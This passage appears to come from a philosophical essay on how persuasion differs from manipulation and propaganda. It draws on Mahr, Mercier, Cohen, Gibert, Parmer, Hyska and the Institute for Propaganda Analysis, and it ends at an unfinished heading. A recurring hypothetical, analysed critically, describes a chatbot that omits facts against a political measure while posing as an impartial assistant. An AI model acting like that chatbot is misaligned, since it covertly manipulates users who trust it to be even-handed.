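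Psychologists have also questioned whether people check what they hear before believing it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught participants invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them right afterwards whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe first and check later. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In a later experiment, participants heard statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not automatically believe them.

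### Drawing the line at vigilance

The line might lie between passing a listener's checks and evading them, which is where Mahr (2017) draws it in *Conviction, persuasion and manipulation*. A speaker can give arguments, which Mahr calls conviction, or ask to be trusted as an expert, which he calls persuasion. Both engage the listener's epistemic vigilance. A manipulator bypasses it by exploiting the way the mind handles information in general, for instance by calling migration a "flood" or by repeatedly mentioning immigration and terrorism in the same sentence. Because she never states that immigrants are terrorists, the listener can't examine that claim or hold her to it. Mahr thinks manipulation seems wrong because the manipulator gets some of the benefits of making a claim without taking responsibility for it.

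*Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul 2021) gives the example of a manager who wants to make John a branch manager. A colleague replies that this is a good idea, "especially now that he has stopped drinking". The manager is likely to consider whether John is a good choice and to accept without question that he used to drink. Hints work differently. If someone asks whether Peter has finished his homework and hears that he has done some of the exercises, she will conclude that he hasn't done them all. Even if he has done them all, the speaker can still say that every word was true.

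Mahr's line is principled, since it applies to both sides of a campaign regardless of whether their causes are good. But it divides some cases strangely. Mahr does not count lying as manipulation, because a liar makes an explicit claim. Iago's insinuations about Othello's wife would then be manipulative, while his false report of seeing her handkerchief in another man's hand would not, although both belong to the same plot. The line is also still open to the ubiquity objection, because it would count an applicant who wears a good suit to an interview as manipulative, since the suit creates an association without making a claim. Mahr recognizes the general problem and limits his account to intentional influence, but this does not exclude the applicant, who chose the suit on purpose.

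The surgeon's case is harder to classify. Her statement that 90% of patients survive is an explicit claim by an expert, and she is answerable for it, so in Mahr's terms it is persuasion. But the wording also has an effect that she knows about and doesn't mention. Being more vigilant against misinformation wouldn't protect her patient from this effect, because the figure is correct.

Whether she has persuaded or manipulated the patient seems to depend on how he reaches his decision. If he takes her wording as a recommendation and follows it because he trusts her, his vigilance has worked and she has persuaded him. If he thinks only about surviving and never considers that one patient in ten dies, the wording has bypassed his judgment.

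Maillat and Oswald's theory in *Defining Manipulative Discourse* (2009) fits the second patient. They argue that a manipulative message makes some background information so prominent that the listener doesn't think of other information that would change his response. In one experiment they cite, people were asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", and up to two-thirds answered "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. On this theory, the surgeon's influence could be tested by asking the patient how many patients die. If her wording works by keeping deaths out of his mind, it should then lose its effect.

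On Maillat and Oswald's account, a speaker can manipulate a listener without harming him or even intending the effect. They describe a man who gets a seriously ill friend to hospital without telling him that the treatment involves needles, which terrify him. They count this as manipulation although it is for the friend's good, so the surgeon's kind motives wouldn't exempt her either. They also think that a sincere disciple who repeats a cult's misleading message can manipulate people without knowing it. By that standard, a surgeon who says "90% survive" out of habit manipulates the second patient as much as one who chose the words for their effect. It seems more natural to say that the surgeon who spoke out of habit misled him by accident.

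A line based on vigilance therefore gives answers that don't depend on approval of the surgeon, but a transcript of what she said isn't enough to determine them. The chatbot that leaves out facts against a driving charge raises a different difficulty. The voter can check everything it tells him and find nothing wrong, but if he takes it for an impartial assistant, he trusts it too much.

### Mercier on gullibility

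Mercier thinks that audiences are harder to trick than these accounts might suggest. In a 2017 review and his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are far less gullible than critics of propaganda suppose, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. One study he discusses found that Nazi radio propaganda increased hostility to Jews where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and had the opposite effect where it had been weak. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. McKenna, in the draft *Sophistry on Steroids?*, likewise attributes the small effects of marketing and propaganda to vigilance, though he adds that people can still be tricked.

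Evidence from the Iraq war supports Mercier's view that propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. Maillat and Oswald note that by the 2003 invasion about half of Americans thought Saddam Hussein had some connection with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they attribute this to the government, which kept presenting Iraq in the context of terrorism. But the political scientists Scott Althaus and Devon Largio found that most Americans already suspected Saddam within days of the attacks, well before the government began to argue for war. This is not entirely reassuring, since a government that wants a war may not need to plant a false belief if it can use one that people already hold.

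A low success rate for persuasion also does not prove that audiences judge well. Someone who rejected every message would never fall for propaganda, but would also ignore sound medical advice. Vigilance is useful only if it leads people to accept good arguments more often than bad ones. Participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiments did so, by about 25 percentage points. If the same is true outside the laboratory, Aristotle was partly right to expect the better case to have an advantage, but the advantage is modest.

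### Listeners who want bad arguments

In "The Marketplace of Rationalizations" (2022), the philosopher Dan Williams describes people who want reasons to believe what they would like to believe, unlike the listeners discussed so far, who want to avoid mistakes. Some beliefs are pleasant or socially useful, for example that one's own party is honest and its opponents are corrupt. People can't simply decide to believe such things, because they need reasons that look good enough to them. When many people want to hold the same belief, Williams argues, a market develops in which commentators and media outlets compete to supply the reasons, and their audiences reward them with money, attention and status.

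The argumentative theory helps explain why such a market can exist. If people reason partly to justify themselves, they have a use for ready-made justifications. They also scrutinize arguments less when they already accept the conclusion, so these justifications needn't be very good. But they must be good enough to repeat to others, which may be why partisan commentators cite figures and experts.

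Suppose a columnist writes for readers who want to hear that their side is right, and picks his evidence to suit them. If they were not exercising any vigilance, he has hardly evaded it, so a line based on vigilance would not count him as a manipulator. That seems correct for readers who know the column is one-sided and want it that way. Other readers, however, may think it is a fair summary of the week's news. They would have checked it more carefully if they had known how he chose his evidence, so he can reasonably be accused of manipulating them.

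## The view that manipulation is a vague or moral concept

A columnist who writes for partisans seems to manipulate some of his readers and not others, and many of them half know what they are reading. Some philosophers think cases like this are hard because "manipulation" has no sharp boundary. Others suspect that people use the word mainly to condemn influence they already think is wrong. Both groups can grant that Iago manipulates and a geometry teacher doesn't, and still doubt that any line between the two will settle disputed cases. Neither has to agree with Gorgias that speech overpowers its listeners.

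### Feinberg's spectrum of force

The simplest reason to expect a blurred boundary is that pressure comes in degrees. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher of law Joel Feinberg placed the ways of getting people to act along a "spectrum of force". It runs from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Feinberg put the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale". On this picture, manipulation shades gradually into persuasion.

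In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) says he thinks the scale measures the wrong thing. He imagines a gang member who stops you in an alley and threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for the same shoes. You might well find the million harder to resist than the threat. Yet most people would say that the gang member coerces you and the rich man manipulates you.

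Many manipulations involve no pressure. Suppose a visitor asks whether Nicky is at home. You know he wrongly thinks it is Wednesday, so you tell him, truthfully, that she isn't home on Wednesdays. Even when there is pressure, we may not be able to classify it by its amount. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" could be a fair warning, emotional pressure or a threat, depending on the couple.

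If Cohen is right, manipulation isn't a range on a single scale, and the comparison with bath water fails. But he replaces that comparison with an argument for vagueness that is harder to answer.

### Why definitions keep failing

A word can be vague in more than one way. "Tall" is vague because height comes in degrees, and we can know a man's exact height without knowing whether he is tall. "Sport" is vague for a different reason. Sports typically involve physical effort, competition and fixed rules, but chess lacks physical effort and mountaineering often lacks competition. Someone could know everything about chess and still not know whether to call it a sport.

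In 1995 the philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued that "manipulation" has this second kind of vagueness, which she called "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connected the word with inhibiting rational deliberation, deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and being unethical, among other things. No single item on her list is necessary or sufficient for an act to be manipulative. Because being unethical is on the list, a moral judgment can sometimes decide whether an act counts as manipulative.

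Cohen reaches a similar conclusion by testing the features that other philosophers have proposed.

If bypassing reason were enough for manipulation, nearly all speech would count, because nearly all speech relies partly on tone, and tone is not a reason. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sarcastic remark, depending on the speaker's tone.

In an example that Cohen takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, James manipulates his cousin Jacques without making him reason badly. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself.

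Manipulation doesn't always involve deception. Research that Cohen cites found that people are more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if he gives a reason, even if it is only "because I have to make some copies". He is using an empty reason as a trick, but the reason is true. Deception isn't always manipulative, either. Suppose a stranger asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he is in a foul mood and doesn't want a conversation, so he says "No clue!" Cohen holds that Smith lies but doesn't manipulate anyone.

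Cohen also suspects that definitions seem to work only because the people who apply them already know what manipulation is. In one example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully answers that she would make useful contacts there, but he also hopes she will bring a friend he wants to meet. In a second version, Dina is attracted to David, and he seeks her out to tell her the same thing. His words and motive are the same, but Cohen thinks David manipulates her only in the second version. It matters who started the conversation, and no one would know to look for that from the definitions Cohen discusses.

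This last argument is weaker than the others, because a definition can be correct even if applying it takes judgment. Lawyers correctly define negligence as a failure to take reasonable care, even though it takes experience to judge what was reasonable on an icy road. The counterexamples are stronger evidence, but each depends on whether the reader would call the case manipulation. Robert Noggle, whose Mistake Account is a recent attempt at a definition, could disagree about some of them.

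### Cohen's ten features

Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), the next chapter of the book, offers a cluster concept built around a metaphor instead of a definition. Cohen begins close to the ubiquity objection, arguing that reasons and non-rational influence mix so thoroughly in ordinary talk that the contrast between them can't identify manipulation. Most of these mixtures are unremarkable, but as certain features of an influence gradually change, it reaches a threshold at which we begin to see one person as operating another like a machine. For Cohen, the concept of manipulation consists in seeing the influence this way. The metaphor explains why Smith's lie isn't manipulation. Smith wants to get rid of the stranger and gives no thought to how the man's mind works, whereas Iago studies Othello and knows exactly which suspicion will move him.

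In the third chapter, *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) lists ten features that contribute to this impression. None is necessary, but the more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case. The table applies them to the surgeon who tells her patient that 90% survive and to the chatbot that leaves out the facts against a driving charge.

| Feature | The surgeon | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
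| Kind of intention (to work the person like a mechanism) | Partly: she picks words for their effect | Partly: it, or whoever set it up, picks facts for their effect |
| Intensity of the intention | Low: she makes one choice of words | Higher if it keeps arguing for as long as he listens |
| Getting into the target's head | Slight: she relies on how people in general hear such figures | Slight, unless it works out what will move this voter |
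| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | Yes: people respond to the wording | Little: anyone can overlook a fact that nobody mentions |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Only if the wording keeps him from thinking about death | Little: he reasons well from one-sided evidence |
| Non-transparency | She hides her reason for the wording | It hides the facts, and that it has left them out |
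| Effect on the target | He may have an operation he would have refused | He may hold an opinion he would have rejected |
| Acting for the influencer's own sake | No | Yes, if it serves a campaign |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | No | Yes, if a campaign wants his vote |
| Low expectation of influence in the situation | No: patients expect surgeons to advise them | Yes for a general assistant, no for a campaign's own website |

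If the chatbot poses as a general assistant while serving a campaign, these answers make it more like a typical manipulator than the surgeon is. If it runs on the campaign's own website, the two are hard to rank, because the chatbot acts for its side but does so openly, while the surgeon acts for her patient's good but relies on an effect he doesn't know about.

Cases can form a continuum from persuasion to manipulation. One surgeon says "90% survive" out of habit. A second chooses the phrase because it tends to win consent. A third has noticed that this patient panics at the word "die", and steers the conversation away from death whenever the patient approaches the subject. A fourth does all this because she needs one more operation to complete a study that will establish her reputation. The fourth surgeon seems clearly manipulative and the first clearly not, but nobody could say which change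 made the difference, and one could add any number of surgeons in between.

These differences among the surgeons are mostly factual. Whether we favour the operation doesn't affect what each surgeon knew, wanted or concealed, so two rival campaigns that used the same tactics should get the same answers in such a table. To that extent, Cohen's theory supports a principled but blurred line.

Cohen's reliance on perception is more of a problem. He gives no formula for combining the ten features and holds that perception determines which combinations qualify. But a supporter of the driving charge may see a chatbot educating the public, while an opponent watching the same exchange sees it manipulating them. If their politics affects what they see, the observer's approval again influences the verdict, through the one part of the theory that the features don't control. Cohen expects readers to disagree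 with a few of his examples and hopes they will accept the great majority. Surveys can test whether people agree to that extent.

### What a blurred boundary can still do

The standard reply to arguments from vagueness is that a boundary can be blurred and still have clear cases on both sides. There is no moment at which a child becomes an adult, but a six-year-old is a child and a forty-year-old is not. Ackerman and Cohen can accept this. Cohen's continuum runs from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of non-manipulative influence, so he denies that the difference is sharp without denying that it exists. A sceptic who argues that no difference exists because no definition has succeeded has confused the lack of a sharp difference with the lack of any difference.

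This reply helps less with the cases in the middle. The law deals with the vagueness of adulthood by choosing a birthday, usually the eighteenth, which is slightly arbitrary but treats everyone alike. But age runs along a single scale, while the ten features have no common unit. No amount of extra information about two speakers would settle whether a small deception for selfish reasons is more manipulative than a large one for the listener's good.

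A rule-maker could still set a threshold by counting features. Psychiatrists do something similar when they diagnose major depression from at least five of nine listed symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. A hospital or an advertising regulator could adopt a rule that an influence is manipulative if it has, say, six of the ten features, and apply that rule to everybody.

But somebody has to choose the number and decide whether all the features count equally, and the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" doesn't settle those choices. A party that relies on emotional films could argue that hiding information matters most, while one that relies on selective statistics could argue for giving more weight to psychological vulnerability. So a rule might be applied even-handedly and still favour one side because of how it was designed.

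Some borderline cases don't need a verdict. It may be accurate to call the second surgeon's wording "slightly manipulative", and her hospital can respond in proportion by asking surgeons to give both figures. Such cases are harder when the consequence is all or nothing. If the patient has already had the operation and now says his consent was invalid, a court can't find that it was slightly invalid, and the reply to vagueness doesn't settle how the court should rule.

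### Doing without a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "principled" non-definitionalists, such as Ackerman and Cohen, who think manipulation cannot be defined, from a looser group of "pragmatic" ones, who doubt that a precise definition is possible or think we can manage without it. The pragmatists don't necessarily doubt that persuasion and manipulation differ, but they don't want to wait for philosophers to agree about the difference.

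Anne Barnhill, who contributed a chapter to Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, proposes that people working on practical questions find the specific feature that made someone complain of manipulation and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. In the surgeon's case, one would ask whether a doctor may choose her words for an effect that her patient doesn't know about, which a medical school could debate without using the word "manipulation".

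Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, also thinks we can answer the important moral questions without defining manipulation, because the answers depend on people's rights. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition could capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation. Under his working definition, influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. Cohen points out that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms.

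Leaving "manipulation" undefined can cause confusion. Cohen warned in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) that people who mean different things by "manipulation" and "deception" without realising it may argue past each other. For example, one person might call an advertisement manipulative because it hides the price, while another denies this because the advertisement puts no pressure on anybody. Both could be right about what the advertisement does but mean different things by "manipulative".

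Barnhill's method would sort out this quarrel, since each person would have to name the feature that worried them. It works less well for someone who has to write a general rule before anyone has complained. That person needs a list of suspicious features, which is part of what a definition would have provided.

### If "manipulation" means "wrongful influence"

The other argument in this family is that a moralized definition of manipulation is circular. Suppose a charity shows a photograph of a starving child and a critic calls the appeal manipulative. If he means only that the appeal is wrongful, calling it manipulative doesn't explain why it is wrong. The reason must be some other fact, such as that the charity staged the photograph.

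This is why Allen Wood wants non-moralized senses of "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation". He thinks moral argument should identify "objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve, not merely appeal to unargued intuitions or express feelings. If "manipulation" refers to such facts, the critic can call the appeal manipulative, point to what makes it so and then argue that it is wrong. The critic can also say that an interrogator was right to manipulate a terrorist. On the moralized reading, that would be a contradiction, because it would mean that the interrogator was right to influence her wrongly.

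Wood's objection applies only to definitions that are fully moralized, such as the definition of "murder" as wrongful homicide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers also want to avoid defining manipulation this way. But a definition can be partly moralized if it names a feature we already have reason to dislike, such as deception or interference with reasoning. Lying, for example, is roughly saying what you believe to be false in order to deceive. This definition doesn't mention wrongness, but it explains why lying has a bad reputation, and it still covers a lie told to save a fugitive's life.

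A partly moralized definition avoids the circle because the feature does the explaining. It can also account for the word's negative tone.

Even a fully moralized definition of manipulation would not make the line between it and persuasion a matter of taste. Jurors who loathed a murder victim can still convict the killer, because they have to judge what he did rather than whether the world is better off. Similarly, someone can judge a campaign's methods wrong while hoping it wins. A moralized definition would conflict with a principled line only if nobody could judge a method without also judging the cause it serves. There is a real risk of confusing the two judgments with guilt trips, but much less with a forged letter.

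### Cohen's defence of manipulation

Philosophers call an act *pro tanto* wrong if there is always some moral reason against it, even when stronger reasons justify it. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may be right to do it, but many people would still think it better if he could have helped her without manipulating her. This suggests the manipulation was pro tanto wrong.

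Cohen rejects this common view. The description of his book (2025) says manipulation is "often morally bad" but not inherently so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it is "not even typically bad". Both can be true, because something very common can often be bad without being bad in most cases. Cohen thinks manipulation has a worse reputation than it deserves because people judge it by extreme examples.

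In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen first argues that none of the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He concludes that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong. He then argues that it isn't pro tanto bad either, because people need it as a "social lubricant" to live together well. It lets them cooperate and get past one another's psychological barriers when giving reasons would fail or make matters worse.

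In one of the opening chapter's everyday examples, a parent tells a daughter who refuses to change out of her pyjamas that dressing faster than the parent will show she is truly grown up. In another, someone late for a meeting exaggerates the cause of the delay so that a sensitive colleague won't feel slighted. Greenspan mentions what might be considered benign manipulation in fiction, where Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it.

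Cohen's first step doesn't quite work as it stands. Even if no single wrong-making feature is present in every manipulation, every manipulation might have at least one such feature, just as all poisons do harm though they share no single mechanism. To rule this out, Cohen needs cases of manipulation with no wrong-making features. The daughter in her pyjamas may be one, although some would say that her parent is taking advantage of her wish to be grown up.

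Cohen's own theory also makes the first step harder for him. He says that recognising manipulation means seeing one person operate another like a machine. Many philosophers influenced by Kant think that this is what is wrong with manipulation. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If the comparison is part of the concept, then every case of manipulation does involve something that looks like disrespect. Cohen might answer that the parent handles her daughter skilfully out of love and doesn't regard her as a thing. That seems true, but it also makes the machine metaphor fit the parent's behaviour less well.

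As for the second step, something can be indispensable to a good life and still be bad in itself. Most people need a dentist's drill to keep their teeth, but all of them would prefer a painless treatment. Perhaps most social manipulation is like that, and we should give it up if we could find an equally kind and effective alternative. Cohen's better examples are cases where this seems wrong. Nobody wishes, for instance, that the parent had frankly explained the family's timetable to her three-year-old.

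The *Journal of Practical Ethics* has arranged a debate between Cohen and Noggle on these questions, titled *Manipulation*. De Marco and Davies, who edited the debate, asked each philosopher to introduce his own view and respond to the other's. Noggle's response is "Reflections on Cohen's Account of Manipulation" (2026). He also discusses Cohen's neutral concept in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised the same year. He grants there that the everyday concept is probably fuzzy enough for a broad, neutral definition to be neither incoherent nor clearly incorrect, and that such a definition may suit scientists who study how organisms influence one another. But he thinks it leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean, because they usually call an influence manipulative partly to criticise it.

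Noggle adds that a neutral definition only postpones the moral question. If soothing a nervous guest and ruining Othello are both manipulation, we still have to explain why one of them is wrong. This is a fair point, and much of his disagreement with Cohen is therefore about what to call manipulation. Cohen defines the term broadly and then has to separate good manipulation from bad, while Noggle would define it more narrowly and exclude the soothing host. The host's conduct differs from Iago's under either definition.

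### Gibert and Parmer on what makes manipulation wrong

Sophie Gibert goes further than Cohen in denying that manipulation is ever wrong *because* it is manipulation, though she accepts that it is sometimes wrong. She argues against the widespread view that manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's reasoning, influences it non-rationally or makes it worse.

*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), a reply to Gibert, describes several of her counterexamples. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness because the jury will like him. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent until he takes risks and plays badly. Each of them deliberately makes someone reason worse. Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong, not even a wrong that is outweighed by their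 good reasons.

Gibert proposes instead that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right that the target has. In a business negotiation, it is acceptable to play on a man's ego but wrong to dredge up sensitive information about him so that he will be too ashamed to bargain well. Both tactics spoil his reasoning, so that can't explain why only the second is wrong. She calls this the Reductive View because it reduces the wrong of manipulation to the wrong of infringing other rights.

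If she is right, the line between persuasion and manipulation may exist but carry no moral weight of its own. The complaint "you manipulated me" would always be incomplete unless the speaker said which right the manipulator had infringed.

Parmer defends the claim that manipulation is wrong *by default*, meaning that if an act is manipulative, that is enough to make it wrong unless something special excuses it. He first questions whether Gibert's examples are as innocent as she thinks. Some writers on negotiation hold that the parties shouldn't bluff or mislead each other. American judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and rugby players can get a penalty for faking an injury. These points weaken Gibert's appeal to intuition but don't overturn it. As Parmer admits, the debates about professional ethics mostly concern deception, and neither the charismatic witness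 nor the taunting player has to deceive anyone.

His second reply is better. Even if these tactics are permissible, that may be because of the conventions of competition. Boxers may knock each other out, but this doesn't make knocking people out innocent in general. A boxer who steps into the ring gives up a right not to be knocked out that he keeps everywhere else. Basketball players and negotiators may similarly give up the right not to be manipulated, for the sake of what the competition makes possible.

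Gibert objects that if people gave up such a right, any manipulation of them would be acceptable, including shaming the negotiator. Parmer answers that giving up one right doesn't mean giving up the others. A guest you invite into your house isn't trespassing, but he still may not break down your door. The shamed negotiator can't complain of manipulation, but he can complain that the other side violated his privacy.

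This works for people who know they are in a contest. It works less well for the customer, although Parmer says he would give the same answer about sales as about negotiation. Walking into a shop doesn't mean that a shopper who has never heard of the effect of seeing high prices first has agreed to have it used on him, and he may well take the saleswoman for an adviser. Parmer might do better to say that she wrongs him slightly. Many shoppers would agree if they learned why she had shown them the suits first.

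Parmer also thinks Gibert has to explain why so many people make the mistake of complaining about manipulation as such. In one case she discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert explains the wrong by saying Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, since she has no general theory of such rights, and he doubts any theory could forbid misleading people while allowing manipulating them.

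That last demand seems easier to meet than he suggests, because the basketball player's taunts needn't mislead anybody. But Gibert still needs some account of which rights people have, and philosophers disagree about rights at least as much as about manipulation. Parmer adds that one of these rights might be a right against manipulation, in which case we would need to know what manipulation is before we could list them all.

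The disagreement makes a practical difference to the surgeon. On Gibert's view, her hospital can ignore whether "90% survive" is manipulative and ask whether the patient had a right to hear the other figure. On Parmer's view, the classification matters, because if the surgeon manipulated the patient, she needs an excuse, and patients don't enter a contest with their doctors. But if Cohen is right about how the concept works, hers is a borderline case, so it is also unclear whether she needs an excuse.

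## The view that propaganda, manipulation and misinformation are political labels

If the surgeon's wording is a borderline case of manipulation, somebody has to decide whether it counts, and the answer may depend on who decides. Her hospital and her patient's lawyer could disagree in good faith. In politics, the people who decide usually have a stake in the result. Some critics therefore hold that "propaganda", "manipulation" and "misinformation" are political labels that reveal who has the authority to judge speech but little about how the speech works.

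Edward Bernays, one of the founders of the American public relations industry, suggested something like this in *Crystallizing Public Opinion* (1923). He wrote that we call advocacy education when we believe in the cause and propaganda when we don't. A fuller version of the argument has three steps:

1. Governments, companies, charities and protest movements all persuade in much the same ways. They select facts, tell vivid stories and enlist people whom the audience trusts.
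2. People call these methods propaganda, manipulation or misinformation mainly when their opponents use them.
3. So the words track the speaker's standing, and to apply them is to claim the right to decide who deserves a hearing.

A critic who argues this way is making a claim about how people use the words "propaganda," "manipulation" and "misinformation," so the history of those words is good evidence for or against it. She can believe in plain facts, unlike the rhetoricians who held that persuasion settles what is true, and she doesn't have to show that all persuasion includes non-rational influence.

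### How "propaganda" became an accusation

*The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, a philosophical paper, traces the word *propaganda* to the name of a body that the Catholic Church set up in the seventeenth century to spread the faith. In Spanish, *propaganda electoral* still just means election advertising. Some American writers between the world wars also used the English word neutrally. The political scientist Harold Lasswell defined propaganda in 1927 as the management of collective attitudes by manipulating significant symbols, and Bernays called his 1928 book on public relations *Propaganda*. By Lasswell's definition, a poster urging people to wash their hands can be propaganda, and so can one urging them to hate their neighbours.

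English has largely lost this neutral sense. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* reports a computer analysis of which words appear in similar contexts in a large collection of texts. The three closest to "propaganda" were "nazi", "nazis" and "hitler". The philosopher Randal Marlin attributes part of the change to the Allies in the Second World War, who applied the word only to their enemies' communications.

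This is good evidence for the critic, because the word "propaganda" got its bad reputation from people who refused to apply it to themselves. But the Allies' enemies included Julius Streicher, whose newspaper *Der Stürmer* called for the extermination of the Jews. The word isn't a bad description of his newspaper just because the Allies were reluctant to use it for their own broadcasts.

### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis

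The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which operated in New York from 1937 to 1942, tried to teach Americans to detect propaganda scientifically. In *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer (2024) uses the Institute's private letters to argue that it had propagandistic aims of its own.

The idea came from conversations between Clyde Miller, a professor of education, and Edward Filene, a businessman who campaigned for President Roosevelt's New Deal. Filene said he wanted schools to teach people how to think instead of what to think. But in June 1937 he warned Miller he would probably limit his contributions if the project was largely "scientific" and not real propaganda against the propaganda of pressure groups.

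In public, the Institute defined propaganda as any expression of opinion or action that people deliberately design to influence others towards a predetermined end, which covers both sides of every campaign. In its first newsletter, it then distinguished bad propaganda from good propaganda, which conformed to "American principles of democracy". The Institute took these principles to include organising for better working conditions and freedom from oppression based on theories of superiority. These aims were admirable, but they were among the most politically disputed of the time. Congress had given collective bargaining legal protection only two years earlier.

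The historian Charles Beard, who sat on the board, saw part of the problem. One draft counted anyone who expresses an opinion as a propagandist, and Beard wrote in the margin, "My God—So is science then!" He also told Miller that Miller was not God and should drop the words "good" and "bad". Yet Beard himself proposed conformity to democratic principles as the test.

Opponents of the New Deal made the same accusation in reverse. In 1937 the *American Mercury*, a conservative magazine, ran a three-part exposé of the Roosevelt administration's propaganda and named Filene as one of the people spreading it. Two years later the psychologist Hadley Cantril, a former president of the Institute, wrote to Miller about constant complaints that the Institute analysed only reactionary propaganda. Miller usually answered that at least 90% of all propaganda was reactionary. A month after Cantril's letter,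 the Institute published a study of Communist propaganda. Another board member, Leonard Doob, had tried to stop the study because he feared it would help people who liked to identify anything progressive with Communism.

Bauer shows that politics influenced what the Institute studied and what it called good, but that doesn't make the Institute's findings false. In 1939 it published a book accusing the radio priest Charles Coughlin of using seven rhetorical devices. Whether he used them depends on what he said in his speeches, not on Miller's politics.

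Bauer's criticism also relies on the Institute's own categories. One of its seven devices was "transfer", in which a speaker borrows the prestige of something the audience respects. Bauer points out that Miller used it in a letter to Bernays, when he answered the charge of being unscientific by listing eminent members of his board. Another device was the "glittering generality", a vague word for something virtuous, and Bauer finds it in the Institute's talk of democracy. Bauer could not have applied the devices to the people who listed them if they were only names for the other side's speech.

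The devices listed by the Institute for Propaganda Analysis are poor signs of manipulation. A campaigner who mentions that most doctors agree with her uses the device called transfer, and so does a quack who wears a white coat. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether most doctors do agree with the campaigner. Bernays made a similar complaint in 1937. He called the Institute superficial and mocked the idea that one could drain off the propaganda with a sieve and keep the truth.

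### Does propaganda work by making people irrational?

Philosophers have tried to do better by describing what propaganda does to its audience. Jason Stanley describes one kind as speech that irrationally closes off options people should consider. In *Propaganda*, Quaranto and Stanley assume that propaganda bypasses reason, and find it puzzling that it often does so "in the mask of reason". Their example is an 1896 book by Frederick Hoffman, who used extensive statistics to argue that Black Americans had less "vital force" than white people.

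The critic's case is stronger if propaganda can look exactly like science, because readers then can't recognise it by its style and will probably trust whomever they regard as a scientific authority. In 1896 many of those authorities would have sided with Hoffman. But readers could also have tested his argument. He treated high death rates as a sign of racial weakness, and anyone could have asked how long white people lived in equally bad conditions.

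In *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, Hyska (2023) denies that propaganda has to involve an irrational audience. One of her counterexamples is Syria under President Hafiz al-Asad. Official media called him the country's "premier pharmacist" and said he had won 99.2% of the vote. According to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, nobody believed this. The regime was showing that it could fill the media with absurdities and make people repeat them. An officer once ordered soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before, and one after another they described glorious visions of the leader. A Syrian who concluded that the regime was powerful, and kept quiet, was reasoning well from the evidence.

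Her other counterexample is what nineteenth-century anarchists called "propaganda by the deed". In 1877, police in Berne attacked protesters for displaying a red flag. The anarchist Paul Brousse thought the spectacle had taught Swiss workers that they were less free than they supposed. Hyska points out that seeing the police attack people for their politics is a good reason to believe this.

Stanley could reply that he is refining the concept and needn't cover every use of the word. Hyska answers that irrationality has many causes and effects that have nothing to do with politics, so a concept built on it is of little use to political theory. She also doesn't think "propaganda" has to be an insult. Left-wing groups have long used it for their own leaflets, while people nearer the centre use it almost always to condemn. On her view, calling something propaganda is often a way of pointing out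 its political agenda, which one can then criticise or support.

If she is right, "propaganda" and "manipulation" mean different things. The Syrian officer was intimidating his soldiers, which is closer to coercion, and the protest in Berne may have been honest persuasion. But "propaganda" is still more than a label for the other side, because whether a broadcast has a political agenda is a factual question, even for people who like the broadcast.

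*The (ir)rationality of propaganda* (2024), a book chapter from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, comes closer to the sceptical view. It argues that the contrast between reason and emotion is contentious, and that rational argument is functionally similar to propaganda because both are attempts to interfere with other people's beliefs. Argument therefore also has a coercive component.

Argument and propaganda share an aim, but this shows only that both are persuasion. They may still differ in how they persuade. The chapter still distinguishes good propaganda from bad on ethical grounds. That distinction could be principled if it depends on the propagandist's methods, but not if it depends on whether his cause is good.

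### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

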